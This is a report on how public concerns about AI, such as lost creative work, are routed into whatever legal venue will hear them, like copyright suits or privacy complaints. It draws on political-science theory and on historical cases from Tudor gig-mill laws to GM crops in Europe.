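# Why public concerns about AI are voiced through whatever legal or institutional venue is available

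## How institutions turn a worry into a claim they can hear

Public concerns about artificial intelligence (AI) often reach courts, regulators and planning boards as claims about something else. People who fear losing their work to AI, or who fear that nobody controls it, sue over copyright, complain about privacy, or object to the land and water that a data center uses. This is partly because each of these bodies has authority over only certain matters, and very few have authority over the loss of a livelihood to a cheaper machine. Political scientists and sociologists of law have studied this pattern for decades, mostly outside AI, in disputes over nuclear power, asbestos, migration and smoke from burning fields. They disagree mainly about how deliberate it is.

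In this report, a venue is an institution with authority to decide a matter, such as a court, regulator, legislature, planning board or bargaining table. The underlying worry is the harm a person most wants to prevent, whether or not any venue recognises it. The stated ground is the reason the person gives in the venue, in terms the venue accepts. Routing is the move from an underlying worry to a different stated ground.

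### An illustrator looks for a venue

In an invented case, a freelance illustrator in the United States draws book covers and magazine pictures. Over two years, her regular clients start using image generators, programs that produce a picture from a written description, and her commissions fall by more than half. The developers trained these programs on huge collections of pictures from the web, including some of hers. Her underlying worry is that she is losing her livelihood.

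To sue, an artist needs a cause of action, which is a set of facts that the law recognises as entitling someone to sue. Losing customers to a cheaper rival doesn't give her one, but the copying of her pictures without permission may. She can therefore bring a copyright claim, though the AI developer will answer that the copying was fair use, an exception that allows some unlicensed copying. She also needs standing, which means she must show a concrete injury of her own, either already suffered or imminent.

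Elsewhere her prospects are worse. American labour law gives employees the right to bargain collectively, but she is an independent contractor. A privacy regulator might act if the training data held her address or photographs of her face, but it has no obvious interest in her drawings. A planning board would listen only if someone proposed a data center near her house, and only about things like noise, water and zoning. Legislators could take up lost work directly, since they can make law about nearly anything, but she would first have to get them interested.

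An artist who complains that a company copied her pictures can go to court, where a judge follows a set procedure and can grant a remedy (whatever a venue can order, such as money, an injunction, a licence condition or a ban). If her complaint is that she can no longer earn a living, in practice she can do little more than write to her representative.

### Which conflicts get a venue at all

An old argument holds that gaps like this one are a normal part of politics. Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, a presidential address to the American Political Science Association, began by observing that any modern society contains billions of potential conflicts, only a few of which become significant. He said that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict from growing is to "provide no arena for it", or to leave every public agency without the power to do anything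 about it. His example was people in big metropolitan areas, who were frustrated because the institutions through which government could act on their problems did not exist. He concluded that "organization is the mobilization of bias", a phrase political scientists still repeat, meaning that institutions always favour some kinds of conflict over others.

Schattschneider's other idea concerns scope, meaning who is in the fight. When a third person joins a quarrel between two others, the balance changes whatever he does, so the losing side has a reason to bring in outsiders and the winning side has a reason to keep them out. An illustrator whose client quietly stops calling is in a very private conflict. On this account, she should look for a ground for complaint that other people share. Copyright is a good candidate because novelists, photographers, musicians and their publishers all own copyrights,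 though few of them care about book covers. But Schattschneider also observed that strong conflicts subordinate weaker ones, and her commissions are a minor item in a large fight over copyright.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, first published in 1993, Jones and Baumgartner (2010) offer an explanation of why a venue that looks closed for decades can open quickly. In what they call a "policy monopoly", a small circle of officials, experts and companies makes policy with little interference. The monopoly rests on rules that limit who takes part and on an idea that hardly anybody will argue against in public, such as progress or economic growth. But people can usually attach several competing images to the same policy. When critics get a different image accepted, officials who had shown no interest in the subject start claiming jurisdiction over it. The critics need not change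 their opponents' minds, and they may win even from a weak position if they find an arena where the other side's money, contacts and expertise are of little use.

For Schattschneider, the weak side improves its chances by drawing more people into the dispute. For Jones and Baumgartner, it can also do so by moving the decision to different officials, without involving more people. A lawsuit, for example, can put a dispute before a new decision-maker without anyone else hearing of it. Jones and Baumgartner would expect officials to show little interest in AI for a long time, then a sudden burst of interest after a change in how people describe the technology, such as from an engine of growth to a machine for copying.

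Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a treatment. A frame need not contain all four, but the illustrator's copyright complaint does. The problem is unlicensed use, the cause is the developer, the judgement is that taking other people's work is wrong, and the treatment is payment or an order to stop. A judge can use this frame almost as it stands. Her other complaint, that her income has fallen, is harder to frame this way. The cause lies somewhere between the developers, her clients and readers who do not mind a generated cover. People disagree about whether anyone did wrong, and the treatment could be anything from retraining to a ban.

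There is good evidence that framing is powerful, but it does not fully apply to the illustrator's case. Entman relies on a well-known experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the cautious programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When it was described as letting 400 die, 22 per cent did. Only the wording differed in the experiment, whereas copying and lost commissions are different injuries, and the illustrator has suffered both. Entman's point about omission is more applicable. He argues that most of the audience will not supply what a frame leaves out, and a copyright complaint leaves out the clients, who decided to stop hiring her.

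### How a loss becomes somebody's fault

All of this assumes that the illustrator already has a complaint. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes how people come to have one, in three stages called naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is telling yourself that an experience has injured you. The paper's example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and for years took it for granted that a man would have trouble breathing after a decade on the job. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only after the workers stopped taking the breathing trouble for granted.

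Blaming is holding a person or organisation at fault and believing that something could be done about it. That belief matters here because Felstiner and colleagues separate a grievance from a complaint against no one in particular, such as one about the weather or inflation. "The market has changed" is a complaint of this kind, whereas "They trained it on my pictures" is a grievance. Claiming is taking the grievance to whoever is responsible and asking for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute when the other side refuses, or stalls for so long that the claimant takes it for a refusal.

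Most injuries never become formal complaints or claims, and most of those drop out early, because people do not notice the injury, blame themselves (the illustrator may decide that her style has dated), or tell only their friends. Court dockets and complaint files are therefore a poor sample of what people worry about, since they include only the worries that became formal complaints or claims, in the form they had taken by then.

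A grievance that reaches a lawyer or a court keeps changing. Felstiner and colleagues cite two studies of lawyers with different findings. In Maureen Cain's study, the client set the objective in 67 of 82 observed cases and the solicitor put it into legal language. In Stewart Macaulay's, lawyers typically talked consumers out of small complaints against shops. Courts then narrow the issues and change what a person can hope to get. Some victims of a defective product may want the manufacturer to make it safely, but courts award only money for unintentional injuries, so a demand for public safety ends as a private payment. Workers around 1900 demanded safer workplaces but settled for a compensation scheme because employers would not give way. People who suffer job discrimination often want only the job at first, but accept money after enough delay.

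The article's boldest claim is that "a transformed dispute can actually become the dispute". By the end, the person may no longer think the original problem is the important one. But Felstiner and colleagues were proposing a programme of research. Much of their support consists of illustrations and other people's studies, and they acknowledge that the early stages are hard to observe.

### How deliberately people choose

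Venue shopping means choosing the available venue most likely to decide in your favour. The term implies a deliberate comparison of options, which seems about right in some cases. Powerful actors do it as well as weak ones. Guiraudon (2000), in *European Integration and Migration Policy*, argued that European governments shopped for venues in this sense. From the early 1980s they developed more and more of their migration and asylum policy in European working groups dominated by law-and-order officials. This let them avoid the national high courts, other ministries and organisations helping migrants that had obstructed stricter controls at home.

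Groups that shop for a venue can also misjudge the results they will get there. *The Development of the EU Asylum Policy*, a later article on the same subject, reports that European cooperation raised the legal standards that protect asylum seekers, largely because the set of European venues changed over time. Pralle (2006), using the case of Canadian towns that restricted lawn and garden pesticides, similarly argues that moving an issue to a new venue sometimes backfires, and that groups work to keep issues out of venues as well as to get them in.

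Groups can choose venues deliberately and still make occasional mistakes. Pralle's (2003) study of Canadian forest campaigners, *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, poses a more serious challenge to the idea that the choice is deliberate. It found the practice more experimental and less calculated than most earlier work had supposed. Groups picked venues partly to suit their organisational needs and identity. They also switched venues because they had come to understand the problem differently, so these moves were not mainly tactical.

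Ley and Weber (2015) tried to reconcile these positions in *The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework* by comparing two campaigns that come close to a natural comparison. Farmers in northern Idaho and eastern Washington grow Kentucky bluegrass for its seed, and after the harvest they burned what was left in the fields. The smoke drifted into Spokane and Coeur d'Alene, where doctors told people with asthma or cystic fibrosis to stay indoors or leave for the season. The worry was the same on both sides of the state line, and the crop, culture and decade were roughly the same, but the venues were different.

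Idaho's legislature was friendly to farming and had passed one of the country's strongest laws shielding farms from lawsuits, so opponents of field burning went to federal court. Their group, Safe Air for Everyone, had about 400 members. It sued in February 2002 under a hazardous-waste statute, arguing that crop residue was solid waste that became hazardous when burned. The judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that farmers had not discarded the residue and were using it to grow the next crop. During the appeal, the group met lawyers from Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, and through them noticed that Idaho's federally approved clean-air plan did not list field burning as a permitted source of pollution. The legislature rushed to amend the plan and the Environmental Protection Agency approved the amendment, but a federal appeals court ruled that the approval was "arbitrary and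 capricious". By March 2008 the two sides had agreed on a smoke management programme under the state's environmental agency, and the legislature had passed it unanimously.

In Washington, the campaigners first spent five years in round-table negotiation with the growers and achieved almost nothing. A new group, Save Our Summers, then brought doctors to the county air pollution board and the state Department of Ecology and made a case based on health. The department's staff understood the research on fine particles and were sympathetic to it, and in 1998 the state ended bluegrass burning altogether.

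Ley and Weber conclude that new groups choose strategically, weighing their own resources, their opponents' resources and how open each venue is. The groups often choose wrongly, and they learn from it. That seems a fair reading of these two cases, but both campaigns won in the end, so the study doesn't cover groups that chose badly and gave up. Some of the evidence also comes from participants' recollections, and Felstiner and colleagues had warned that people's memories of why they acted shift to fit the outcome. Ley and Weber call their findings suggestive.

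*Lobbying venue selection under separation of powers and resource constraints* (Gause and Lorenz, 2024) examines more than a million reports that lobbyists filed with the US government between 2008 and 2016. Organisations with few lobbyists on an issue tended to choose between Congress and the executive agencies based on where their partisan allies were in control. Organisations with many lobbyists more often went to both. This suggests that organisations choose between venues when they lack the resources to use them all. However, the data exclude the courts and cover only organisations that can already pay a lobbyist.

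People also often simply go where something is already happening. *Shopping in the political arena*, a survey of charter school advocates in three US states, found that like-minded lawmakers mattered, but also that any venue already working on the issue attracted most of the advocates. An illustrator may be swayed more by other artists' lawsuits than by any comparison of venues.

In the early 2000s, the litigation researchers Chris Hilson and Ellen Andersen developed the idea of a legal opportunity structure, meaning how open a legal system is to a given group. It depends on things like who may sue, what it costs, what law already exists and how receptive the judges are. Vanhala (2012), in *Legal Opportunity Structures and the Paradox of Legal Mobilization*, found that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other British environmental groups went to court more and more over twenty years, even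 though they often lost, struggled to establish standing and sometimes had to pay the other side's costs. The idea would seem to predict instead that groups stay away from a legal system that is closed to them. Vanhala argues that these groups were trying to change the structure itself, because a case they lost on its substance could still loosen the rules on standing or costs for the next one.

A later comparison is stronger evidence against the prediction. In *Is Legal Mobilization for the Birds?*, Vanhala (2017) compared environmental groups in the United Kingdom, France, Finland and Italy, and found that legal opportunity structures could not explain differences between groups in the same country. Because those groups face the same courts and rules, the differences must come from something about the groups themselves, which is roughly what Pralle had argued from the Canadian forest case.

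Together, the studies suggest that rules and money determine which venues are available, and that identity, habit and past experience determine much of what happens after that. Nearly all of this evidence concerns organisations. There is little beyond the framework of naming, blaming and claiming on what an individual like the illustrator does before she joins one.

### Three mechanisms

Three different things can put a worry about lost work into a copyright complaint, and they leave different traces.

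The first is strategic choice. The illustrator, or her lawyer, knows what worries her, considers the available venues and chooses the grounds most likely to succeed. When the prospects change, the grounds change too, but the worry stays the same. Members of Safe Air for Everyone, for example, cared about smoke throughout, but within a few years their lawyers argued first that crop residue was hazardous waste and then that an agency had improperly approved an amendment.

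Filtering requires no plan by the person complaining. She describes her whole concern, and the venue's rules exclude the parts it cannot decide. Felstiner and colleagues borrow an exercise from mediator training in which a wife has hit her husband's lover with a rock. The police and the court deal with the assault, and the marriage comes up again only when the judge sends the two women to a mediator. In the Idaho waste case, the judge had to decide whether residue was waste, and evidence about asthma could not settle that. One participant told Ley and Weber that the suit had built a strong public record of harm, but that the group "still couldn't find a legal angle to stop this practice". A researcher could detect filtering by comparing what people first said with what appeared in the pleadings or the decision.

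Attribution changes how people see their own grievance, and they come to blame what they can act against. The illustrator may begin by putting her bad year down to luck or fashion, then hear that artists are suing a developer and become angry at the developer. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme on which a woman told how she had won damages from the police after a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. They read this as a legal victory turning shame into outrage. That may be right, but the callers could equally have been furious all along and seen no point in saying so.

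The distinction matters for judging whether a claimant is sincere. Only a claimant who chooses strategically knows that the ground of her claim differs from her worry. With filtering, she may find out when she reads the judgment, and with attribution there is no longer any difference to notice.

### A model, with invented numbers

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of venue choice. Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty (2004), in *Whose Ear (or Arm) to Bend?*, for instance, modelled a lobbyist deciding between an agency and the legislature, and showed that such choices can upset the "ally principle", the rule of thumb that legislators should delegate to officials who share their views. What follows is far cruder and serves only as an illustration. Suppose a claimant picks the venue with the highest value of

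(chance of winning × share of the harm the remedy removes × size of the harm) − cost.

Say the illustrator expects to lose $100,000 in commissions over the coming years. Every figure below is made up.

| Venue and ground | Chance of winning | Share of harm removed | Cost to her | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Join a copyright class action | 30% | 5% | $300 | $1,200 |
| File a privacy complaint | 20% | 1% | $100 | $100 |
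| Campaign for a law to compensate displaced artists | 1% | 60% | $2,000 | −$1,400 |
| Bring her own copyright suit | 30% | 20% | $50,000 | −$44,000 |

The class action is her best option, with an expected value of $1,200. She has a 30 per cent chance of winning $5,000, which averages to $1,500 before $300 in costs. That $1,500 is 1.5 per cent of the $100,000 harm, and even if she wins, she is still $95,000 short. The compensation law would help her far more than anything else on the list, but pursuing it alone is worth less than doing nothing.

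She would switch to the campaign if its chance of success rose above about 5.3 per cent, with everything else unchanged. Joining with other artists would also help, much as Schattschneider would have predicted. If an artists' association cut her share of the campaign's cost to $100 and raised the chance of success to 3 per cent, the campaign would be worth $1,700 to her, more than the lawsuit. So whether anybody argues openly about lost work may depend on whether the people losing it have an organisation.

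The pattern can appear without anyone doing this exact arithmetic. A lawyer who works for a share of the award makes a similar calculation when deciding which clients to take, and the illustrator learns which kinds of case lawyers will accept.

The formula leaves out what a losing case can bring, such as the medical record in Idaho or the looser rules on standing in Britain, so it undervalues long shots for groups that plan to keep pursuing the issue. It also leaves out identity. It assumes a claimant uses one venue at a time, which is more realistic for poor claimants than for rich ones. Finally, it treats the harm as fixed, whereas Felstiner and colleagues would expect the claimant's idea of the harm to change as the case goes on.

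### Or perhaps she means it

A simpler rival explanation is that people have several sincere concerns at once and voice the one that the available venue can address. Someone who tells the dentist about a sore tooth but not a bad knee isn't using the tooth as a cover for the knee. The illustrator may be frightened about money and also, separately, angry that a company copied her drawings without asking.

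In an example from Entman, a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when survey questions stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the questions stressed public health. Respondents cared about both, and each question emphasized one of them, so it would be odd to call either answer a disguise for the other. The Idaho campaign also combined different concerns. Doctors who were worried about lungs were joined by estate agents and chambers of commerce, who objected that smoke was bad for property and tourism. Such mixed concerns make it hard to assess the proxy thesis, the claim that opposition voiced on one ground, such as a data center's water use, comes mainly from another, such as dislike of AI.

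Entman doubted that anyone could establish which of several differently framed opinions is the public's real one, because people would first have to agree on which frame was fairest. He may be right about real opinions in general, but it is easier to find out what a person would do if one of her complaints went away.

Suppose the developer pays the illustrator for the past copying and retrains its program only on licensed pictures, but the program keeps taking her clients. If copyright was only a way to get into court, her opposition should stay about the same, and she should start looking for another ground. If copying was a concern in its own right, her opposition should drop by whatever part of it the copying made up. Some opposition will remain in either case, so a continued objection doesn't show which explanation is right. The size of the drop helps to show that, as does whether she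 had mentioned her next objection before.

Another test is whether people drop a claim once a venue will hear their underlying worry. If a legislature set up a fund for displaced artists and copyright claims dried up, that would suggest artists had been using copyright to voice a worry about losing work. If they applied to the fund and kept suing, that would suggest copyright was a separate concern. The smoke campaigns offer a rough version of this comparison. Washington's campaigners had an agency that would consider health arguments and argued about health, while Idaho's had no such agency and argued about waste. Two cases cannot settle much, but it is hard to believe that people in northern Idaho cared about the classification of crop residue for its own sake.

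A third kind of evidence is who objects, and when they began to. If illustrators who are still fully booked resent the copying as much as those who have lost most of their work, the copying is a grievance in its own right. If resentment rises with lost income, illustrators seem more likely to be voicing a worry about income through a complaint about copying, though people who have lost money may also just have more reason to resent everything about the company.

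Attribution is the hard case for all of these tests. An illustrator who began to blame the copying only after hearing about the lawsuits sincerely blames it, and she may behave exactly like one who minded from the start. We could tell them apart only with a record of what they thought before then. Felstiner and colleagues wanted research that follows people over time, starting before they make any claim. They expected it to be difficult, partly because asking people whether they have been injured tends to make them think they have been.

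## Historical cases: earlier technologies argued on borrowed grounds

Most tests for telling a borrowed ground from a sincere one take time, because they depend on what people do after a venue has dealt with their complaint. In each of the five disputes below, from woollen mills to genetically modified crops, people opposed a new technology on grounds that an institution already recognised, and enough time has passed to see what they won and what they did next.

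The five cases cannot show how often people's stated grounds differ from their worries, because writers remember these disputes for that apparent mismatch. Disputes in which people said exactly what bothered them rarely make such a list. Historians also have to infer motives from documents, which are far more plentiful for a bandleader with a press agent than for a man who attacked a mill at night. Opponents, officials or people with something to sell wrote many of these documents.

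### Gig mills and a Tudor law

Gig mills, which brushed up the nap of woollen cloth before it was cut, worried the skilled workers called shearmen who did this job by hand. A local history, *Horningsham Mills (Wiltshire And Somerset Woollen Mills)*, reports that at one Wiltshire gig mill a man and a boy could do in two hours what thirty men did in a day, and that 500 shearmen destroyed it in 1767. The Tolpuddle Martyrs museum's website describes two or three hundred Somerset shearers attacking mills near Frome in December 1797, and a strike against gig mills at Warminster in 1802. Violence was dangerous for the workers, and the authorities hanged a man named Joseph Stephens after an attack in January 1800 on the cloth of a Gloucestershire firm that had pioneered the shearing frame, a machine that cut the nap, the next step in the process.

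But the shearmen also had a law on their side. A mid-sixteenth-century statute from the reign of Edward VI prohibited gig mills, for the stated reason that they spoiled the cloth, and nobody had repealed it. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history of the period, notes that it was unclear whether the new machines were the ones the Tudors had banned.

A House of Commons committee that considered the matter in 1806 looked mainly at the quality of the work. Once its members believed that the machine did not harm the fabric and finished it at least as well as a man could, they saw no reason to enforce the ban. The shearing frame was no easier to challenge. It had let employers in Leeds do without some of their men, but because it was a new invention, no Tudor law covered it and it lay outside the committee's strict remit.

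The complaint about quality had some basis, though. William Hirst, a Leeds manufacturer, later claimed that Yorkshire cloth made before 1813 could not withstand gig finishing, although cloth from the west of England could. He also claimed credit for solving the problem, so he may have exaggerated it. Still, a Yorkshire worker who said in 1806 that the machine would ruin the cloth may have been right, even if fear was also a motive.

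A second group of petitioners was fairly open about its real concern. Yorkshire had thousands of small master clothiers who made cloth at home with their families and a few hired men. They asked Parliament to enforce two other sixteenth-century laws, one limiting the number of looms in one building and one requiring apprenticeships. The House of Commons' *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) records their argument that factories would end home production and turn an independent man into "a journeyman working for hire".

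In answer to that fear, the committee found that the factories that had caused the alarm made at most 8,000 pieces of cloth a year. The county's output of broad cloth had risen from 190,332 pieces in 1792 to 300,237 in 1805, so nearly all the growth had come from the home producers. The committee added that even if merchants had been rushing to build factories, Parliament should not have stopped them, because every Briton had a right to use his capital as he liked if he did not infringe the rights of others.

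So the small clothiers had a venue where they could raise their underlying worry. Those who heard it disagreed about the facts and objected to the remedy on principle. The case suggests that people with such a venue may still borrow a ground, because an old statute obliges officials to give some answer even when they have no sympathy for the person citing it.

Parliament suspended the old wool laws year by year from 1803, then repealed them in the *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809*. The shearmen received no compensation. By 1812 their Yorkshire counterparts were smashing shearing frames as Luddites. The committee had qualified its optimism about home production with the words "at present at least", and factories did replace most of it over the rest of the century.

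### Sousa and the talking machine

John Philip Sousa, the American bandleader who composed "The Stars and Stripes Forever", seems to have borrowed in the other direction. He wanted something that copyright law could easily provide, and he argued for it in public as a defence of other people's music-making.

By 1906, phonographs and player pianos were reproducing popular compositions without any payment to the composers. In his magazine article *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, Sousa (1906) predicted that the amateur musician would disappear, along with "a host of vocal and instrumental teachers". He also expected machines to replace dance orchestras, country bands and public singers, and worried that the national chest might shrink. He didn't turn to royalties until well into the article, and called them a detail of personal interest. He then admitted that they were his immediate reason for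 writing, because Congress was considering a new copyright bill.

According to *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* (Warfield, 2009), Sousa began by arguing at congressional hearings in June 1906 that a record was a "writing", which the Constitution allowed Congress to protect. He also said it was unfair for a company to buy one copy of a march and make a thousand discs from it. Warfield thinks Sousa had reason to doubt that either point would move the public, because as a young man he had conducted an unauthorised production of *H.M.S. Pinafore*, and American audiences had not minded that Gilbert and Sullivan went unpaid. So he added a third argument, that "these infernal machines" had replaced the singing people used to do outside their houses on summer evenings.

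That argument seems to have interested the committee more than the constitutional one. Senator Reed Smoot of Utah wondered whether people sang less because they no longer lived so close to nature. But one newspaper pointed out that the bill would not abolish the phonograph, only make its manufacturers pay. A representative of the American Graphophone Company observed that Sousa's own band made records. Sousa replied, truthfully, that he took no personal part in them, but this did little to answer the objection.

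In February 1908, the Supreme Court ruled in *White-Smith v. Apollo*, a music publisher's suit against a maker of piano rolls, that the rolls were not copies under the copyright act. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes agreed but suggested that Congress might want to widen the law, which it did in March 1909. Composers gained control over the first recording of a work. After that, anyone could record it under a compulsory licence by paying two cents for each disc or roll, so the company in Sousa's example would now owe $20 for its thousand discs.

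This gave composers much of what they had asked for, but teachers and dance orchestras got nothing, because the licence let the machines spread as fast as before. A generation later, working musicians took up the matter themselves through collective bargaining. In 1942, their union, the American Federation of Musicians, stopped its members from making records until the record companies agreed to pay into a fund that hired musicians to give free public concerts.

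Sousa's later behaviour gives some reason to doubt that he meant what he said about amateurs. When he met Thomas Edison in 1923, after the royalty question was settled, he praised the phonograph for spreading good taste and said nothing about vanishing amateurs. That is roughly what one would expect if his concern for amateurs had been a borrowed ground. But fourteen years had passed since the new law, and he may have noticed by then that people who bought records still came to concerts.

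Warfield concludes that money was Sousa's main motive but allows that his concern may have been sincere. Sousa could fear for amateur musicians and for his income at the same time, because amateurs were his customers. His publishers sold his best-known march in versions for banjo, zither, mandolin and six hands at one piano, and the amateurs who bought that music then bought tickets to hear him conduct it.

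### The National Data Center

In April 1965, a committee of American economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale recommended that the federal government bring its statistics together in a national data center. It did so because twenty agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often could not find out what existed (Kraus, 2013, *Statistical Déjà Vu*).

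Edgar Dunn, a consultant who reviewed the idea for the Bureau of the Budget, thought that making the files compatible mattered more than putting them in one place. But his report listed 9,000 tapes that a center might hold. Yorsz (1976) explains in *A Study of the Movement for A National Statistical Data Center* that Dunn meant only to preserve the tapes until somebody could judge their value, but readers took the list as the start of something much bigger.

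Congress held hearings in June and July 1966. The House hearings took place before the Special Subcommittee on Invasion of Privacy, whose name made clear that it was ready to hear objections about privacy. Newspapers ran headlines such as "A Giant Peeping Tom". The Daughters of the American Revolution passed a resolution warning of blackmail, and a nun in Michigan wrote to her congressman about the "Computer dossier data bank". Dunn told colleagues in a memorandum that he did not have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off".

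The law professor Arthur Miller called the proposals a "lightning rod" for vague discontent with the computer revolution. On this view, people opposed this particular building because they had no way to vote against computers in general. Miller's article *Personal Privacy in the Computer Age* (1969) compared the pressure to regulate computing with the pressures that had led to regulation of railways and airlines.

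Some later writing fits Miller's explanation. A 1972 article on data banks in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine began with a growing feeling of "depersonalization and impotence", which many people blamed on the computer, and then treated the danger as a threat to privacy. A year later, an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare similarly reasoned that safeguards for computerised records should centre on privacy because concern about the records did.

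The Privacy Act of 1974 then gave people rights to see and correct the records that federal agencies kept on them, and to sue when agencies refused. For private companies' data banks, the bill described in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* offered only a study. The right to inspect a file was useful, but it would not have stopped people from feeling powerless in front of a computer.

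Even so, the evidence that people meant what they said about privacy is stronger here than in the other American cases. Miller had warned in *The Atlantic* in 1967 that a central computer might become the heart of a government surveillance system, so he evidently thought the danger was real. Cornelius Gallagher, the New Jersey congressman who chaired the House subcommittee, listed specific threats, including errors in the data, misuse by staff and intrusion by people with remote access. He accepted that the planners had no wish to build dossiers, but he worried about control as much as about secrets, and feared "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" over the years.

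The critics also stayed focused on privacy after they had won. Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center in August 1968, and the government never built it. Senators still kept investigating existing files, which held more than three billion records on individuals, according to one Senate survey. If privacy had been a pretext for attacking computers, the critics would probably have moved to another objection once the center was stopped.

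People who feared losing work to computers had a separate venue. In 1964 Congress created a national commission on automation, which in February 1966 recommended public service jobs and a minimum income. Worried workers are therefore less likely to have turned to the privacy hearings for lack of an alternative, though this is little evidence about the people who wrote letters. Yorsz interviewed eight people about the affair, including Ruggles, Dunn and the director of the Budget Bureau, but not Gallagher or any of the letter writers. We probably can't find out how the letter writers felt about computers before they saw the headlines.

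The victory was also narrower than it looked. *Look* magazine pointed out in 1968 that federal agencies could already match records with one another, which amounted to a shared data center.

### Cell towers

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 forbids state and local governments to regulate the placement of cell towers and other wireless equipment on the basis of the environmental effects of radio emissions, provided the equipment meets federal emissions limits. Courts have read "environmental effects" to include effects on health. A resident may still say at a zoning hearing that she is afraid of radiation, but the board cannot refuse the tower for that reason, and it must support any refusal with substantial evidence in a written record.

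Appearance and property values remain lawful grounds for opposing a cell tower, so residents who want to win have good reason to talk about those. Phone companies and judges have noticed this. In *AT&T Wireless v. City of Carlsbad* (2003), a federal court in California held that a fear of falling house prices does not count if it rests on a fear of emissions. The judge therefore had to examine the reason behind the stated objection, which courts seldom do, and a resident who said that emissions might scare off buyers could weaken her own side's case.

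Many people find cell towers ugly, so not every complaint about the view is a disguised complaint about radiation. Companies go to some trouble to hide the towers. The one in *T-Mobile South v. City of Roswell*, a Georgia dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 2015, was to be a 108-foot artificial tree. Such disguises suggest that people dislike the look of a bare pole, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. A company may pay for them because appearance is the one objection it knows the board can act on.

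Residents who argue about appearance can win a tower disguised as a pine, a lower tower or a different site, but none of these changes the emission limits. Anyone whose real fear is radiation has to take it to the Federal Communications Commission, which sets the limits, and then to a federal appeals court. A group of campaigners did so, and in 2021 the appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission had not adequately explained why its 1996 limits still protected people against harms other than cancer. The court ordered a better explanation but left the limits in force, and local boards still could not consider the question.

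### Genetically modified crops in Europe

For many years, the European Union assessed a genetically modified crop's risks to health and the environment to decide whether farmers could grow it. Some opponents had other concerns, such as a handful of companies owning the seed that farmers depend on, but to affect a decision they had to find a health or environmental risk.

The evidence about what ordinary people had in mind is unusually good because researchers asked them at the time. For *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran 55 focus groups in five countries. Participants raised questions that a toxicology study could not answer, such as why anyone needed genetically modified crops, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies.

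Wynne, a British sociologist of science, developed the point in *Creating Public Alienation* (2001). He argued that officials interpreted such questions either as mistakes about risk, which better information would correct, or as private ethical feelings, which they could respect and then set aside. In his account, ordinary people stated their concerns openly, and became more distrustful when institutions recast those concerns as misunderstandings of science. Wynne's explanation is a form of filtering in which the filtering itself creates new grievances.

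In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), the American science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz explained why research often makes a conflict harder to settle once it has become technical. Nature is so complicated that scientists in different fields can study the same thing and reach different, equally respectable conclusions about what matters. A molecular biologist may look at a genetically modified plant and see a precise change to one gene, while an ecologist sees pollen drifting from it into wild relatives. Each side can find real science that suits its values, and further research gives both sides more of it. Sarewitz wanted people to argue out the conflict of values in politics first, then ask scientists to help with whatever goal they had chosen.

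His argument is weakened by its assumption that the opponents disagreed mainly about values, because many Europeans were plainly afraid of the food. In 1996, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that a fatal brain disease was probably linked to eating infected beef. Someone who refused to believe the next assurance about food was worried about both health and the institutions, and it would be presumptuous to say which worry was the real one.

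International trade law pushed the dispute further towards risk. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the EU was blocking their genetically modified crops. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals through an undeclared moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, and that six countries had banned particular crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel said it was not deciding whether genetically modified products were safe in general. It also did not have to decide whether a government could refuse them because its citizens disliked the companies involved, since the trade agreement it applied required such measures to rest on scientific evidence of risk.

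A 2015 change to EU rules on growing genetically modified crops came close to a natural test of whether governments would use a route that required no claim about risk. Governments could now restrict the growing of an approved crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. During a transition period, they could also ask for their territory to be excluded from an approval without giving a reason, and the exclusion took effect unless the company objected. Seventeen countries, most of the EU's members, asked for this, as did regions of two others, and no company objected.

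That suggests that governments, at least, had been using arguments about risk to express other objections. But they gave up little by opting out, because few of their farmers were growing the crops, and a government that did believe in the health risk would also have opted out because it was easy. The change also didn't address who owns the seed. Corporate control came up in a different venue, EU merger law, when the German company Bayer bought Monsanto, the best-known maker of modified seed. The European Commission reviewed whether the purchase would reduce competition, leaving farmers with higher prices and fewer choices. It approved the deal in 2018 after Bayer agreed to sell large parts of its own seed business, and the enlarged company kept Monsanto's seed patents.

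## Court records: job loss argued as copyright infringement

Writers and artists in the United States who fear that AI will take their work have mostly gone to court as copyright owners. *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* (Slater, 2025) reports that rightsholders had more than forty copyright cases pending against generative AI developers by June 2025. It also observes that job protection had become a core argument in the copyright debate.

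Copyright gives plaintiffs a stronger case than the Tudor statute gave the shearmen, because AI developers did copy books and pictures and mostly argue that the law allowed it. Since 2025, judges have also had to decide whether they may consider authors' lost income when the AI's output copies nothing.

### Why creative workers reach for copyright

The rule against suing over customers lost to a cheaper rival is very old. In 1410, two Gloucester schoolmasters sued a newcomer for opening a competing school and forcing down their fees, and an English court held that they had no claim. American law treats fair competition in much the same way, though it lets an illustrator sue a rival for passing off its own pictures as hers.

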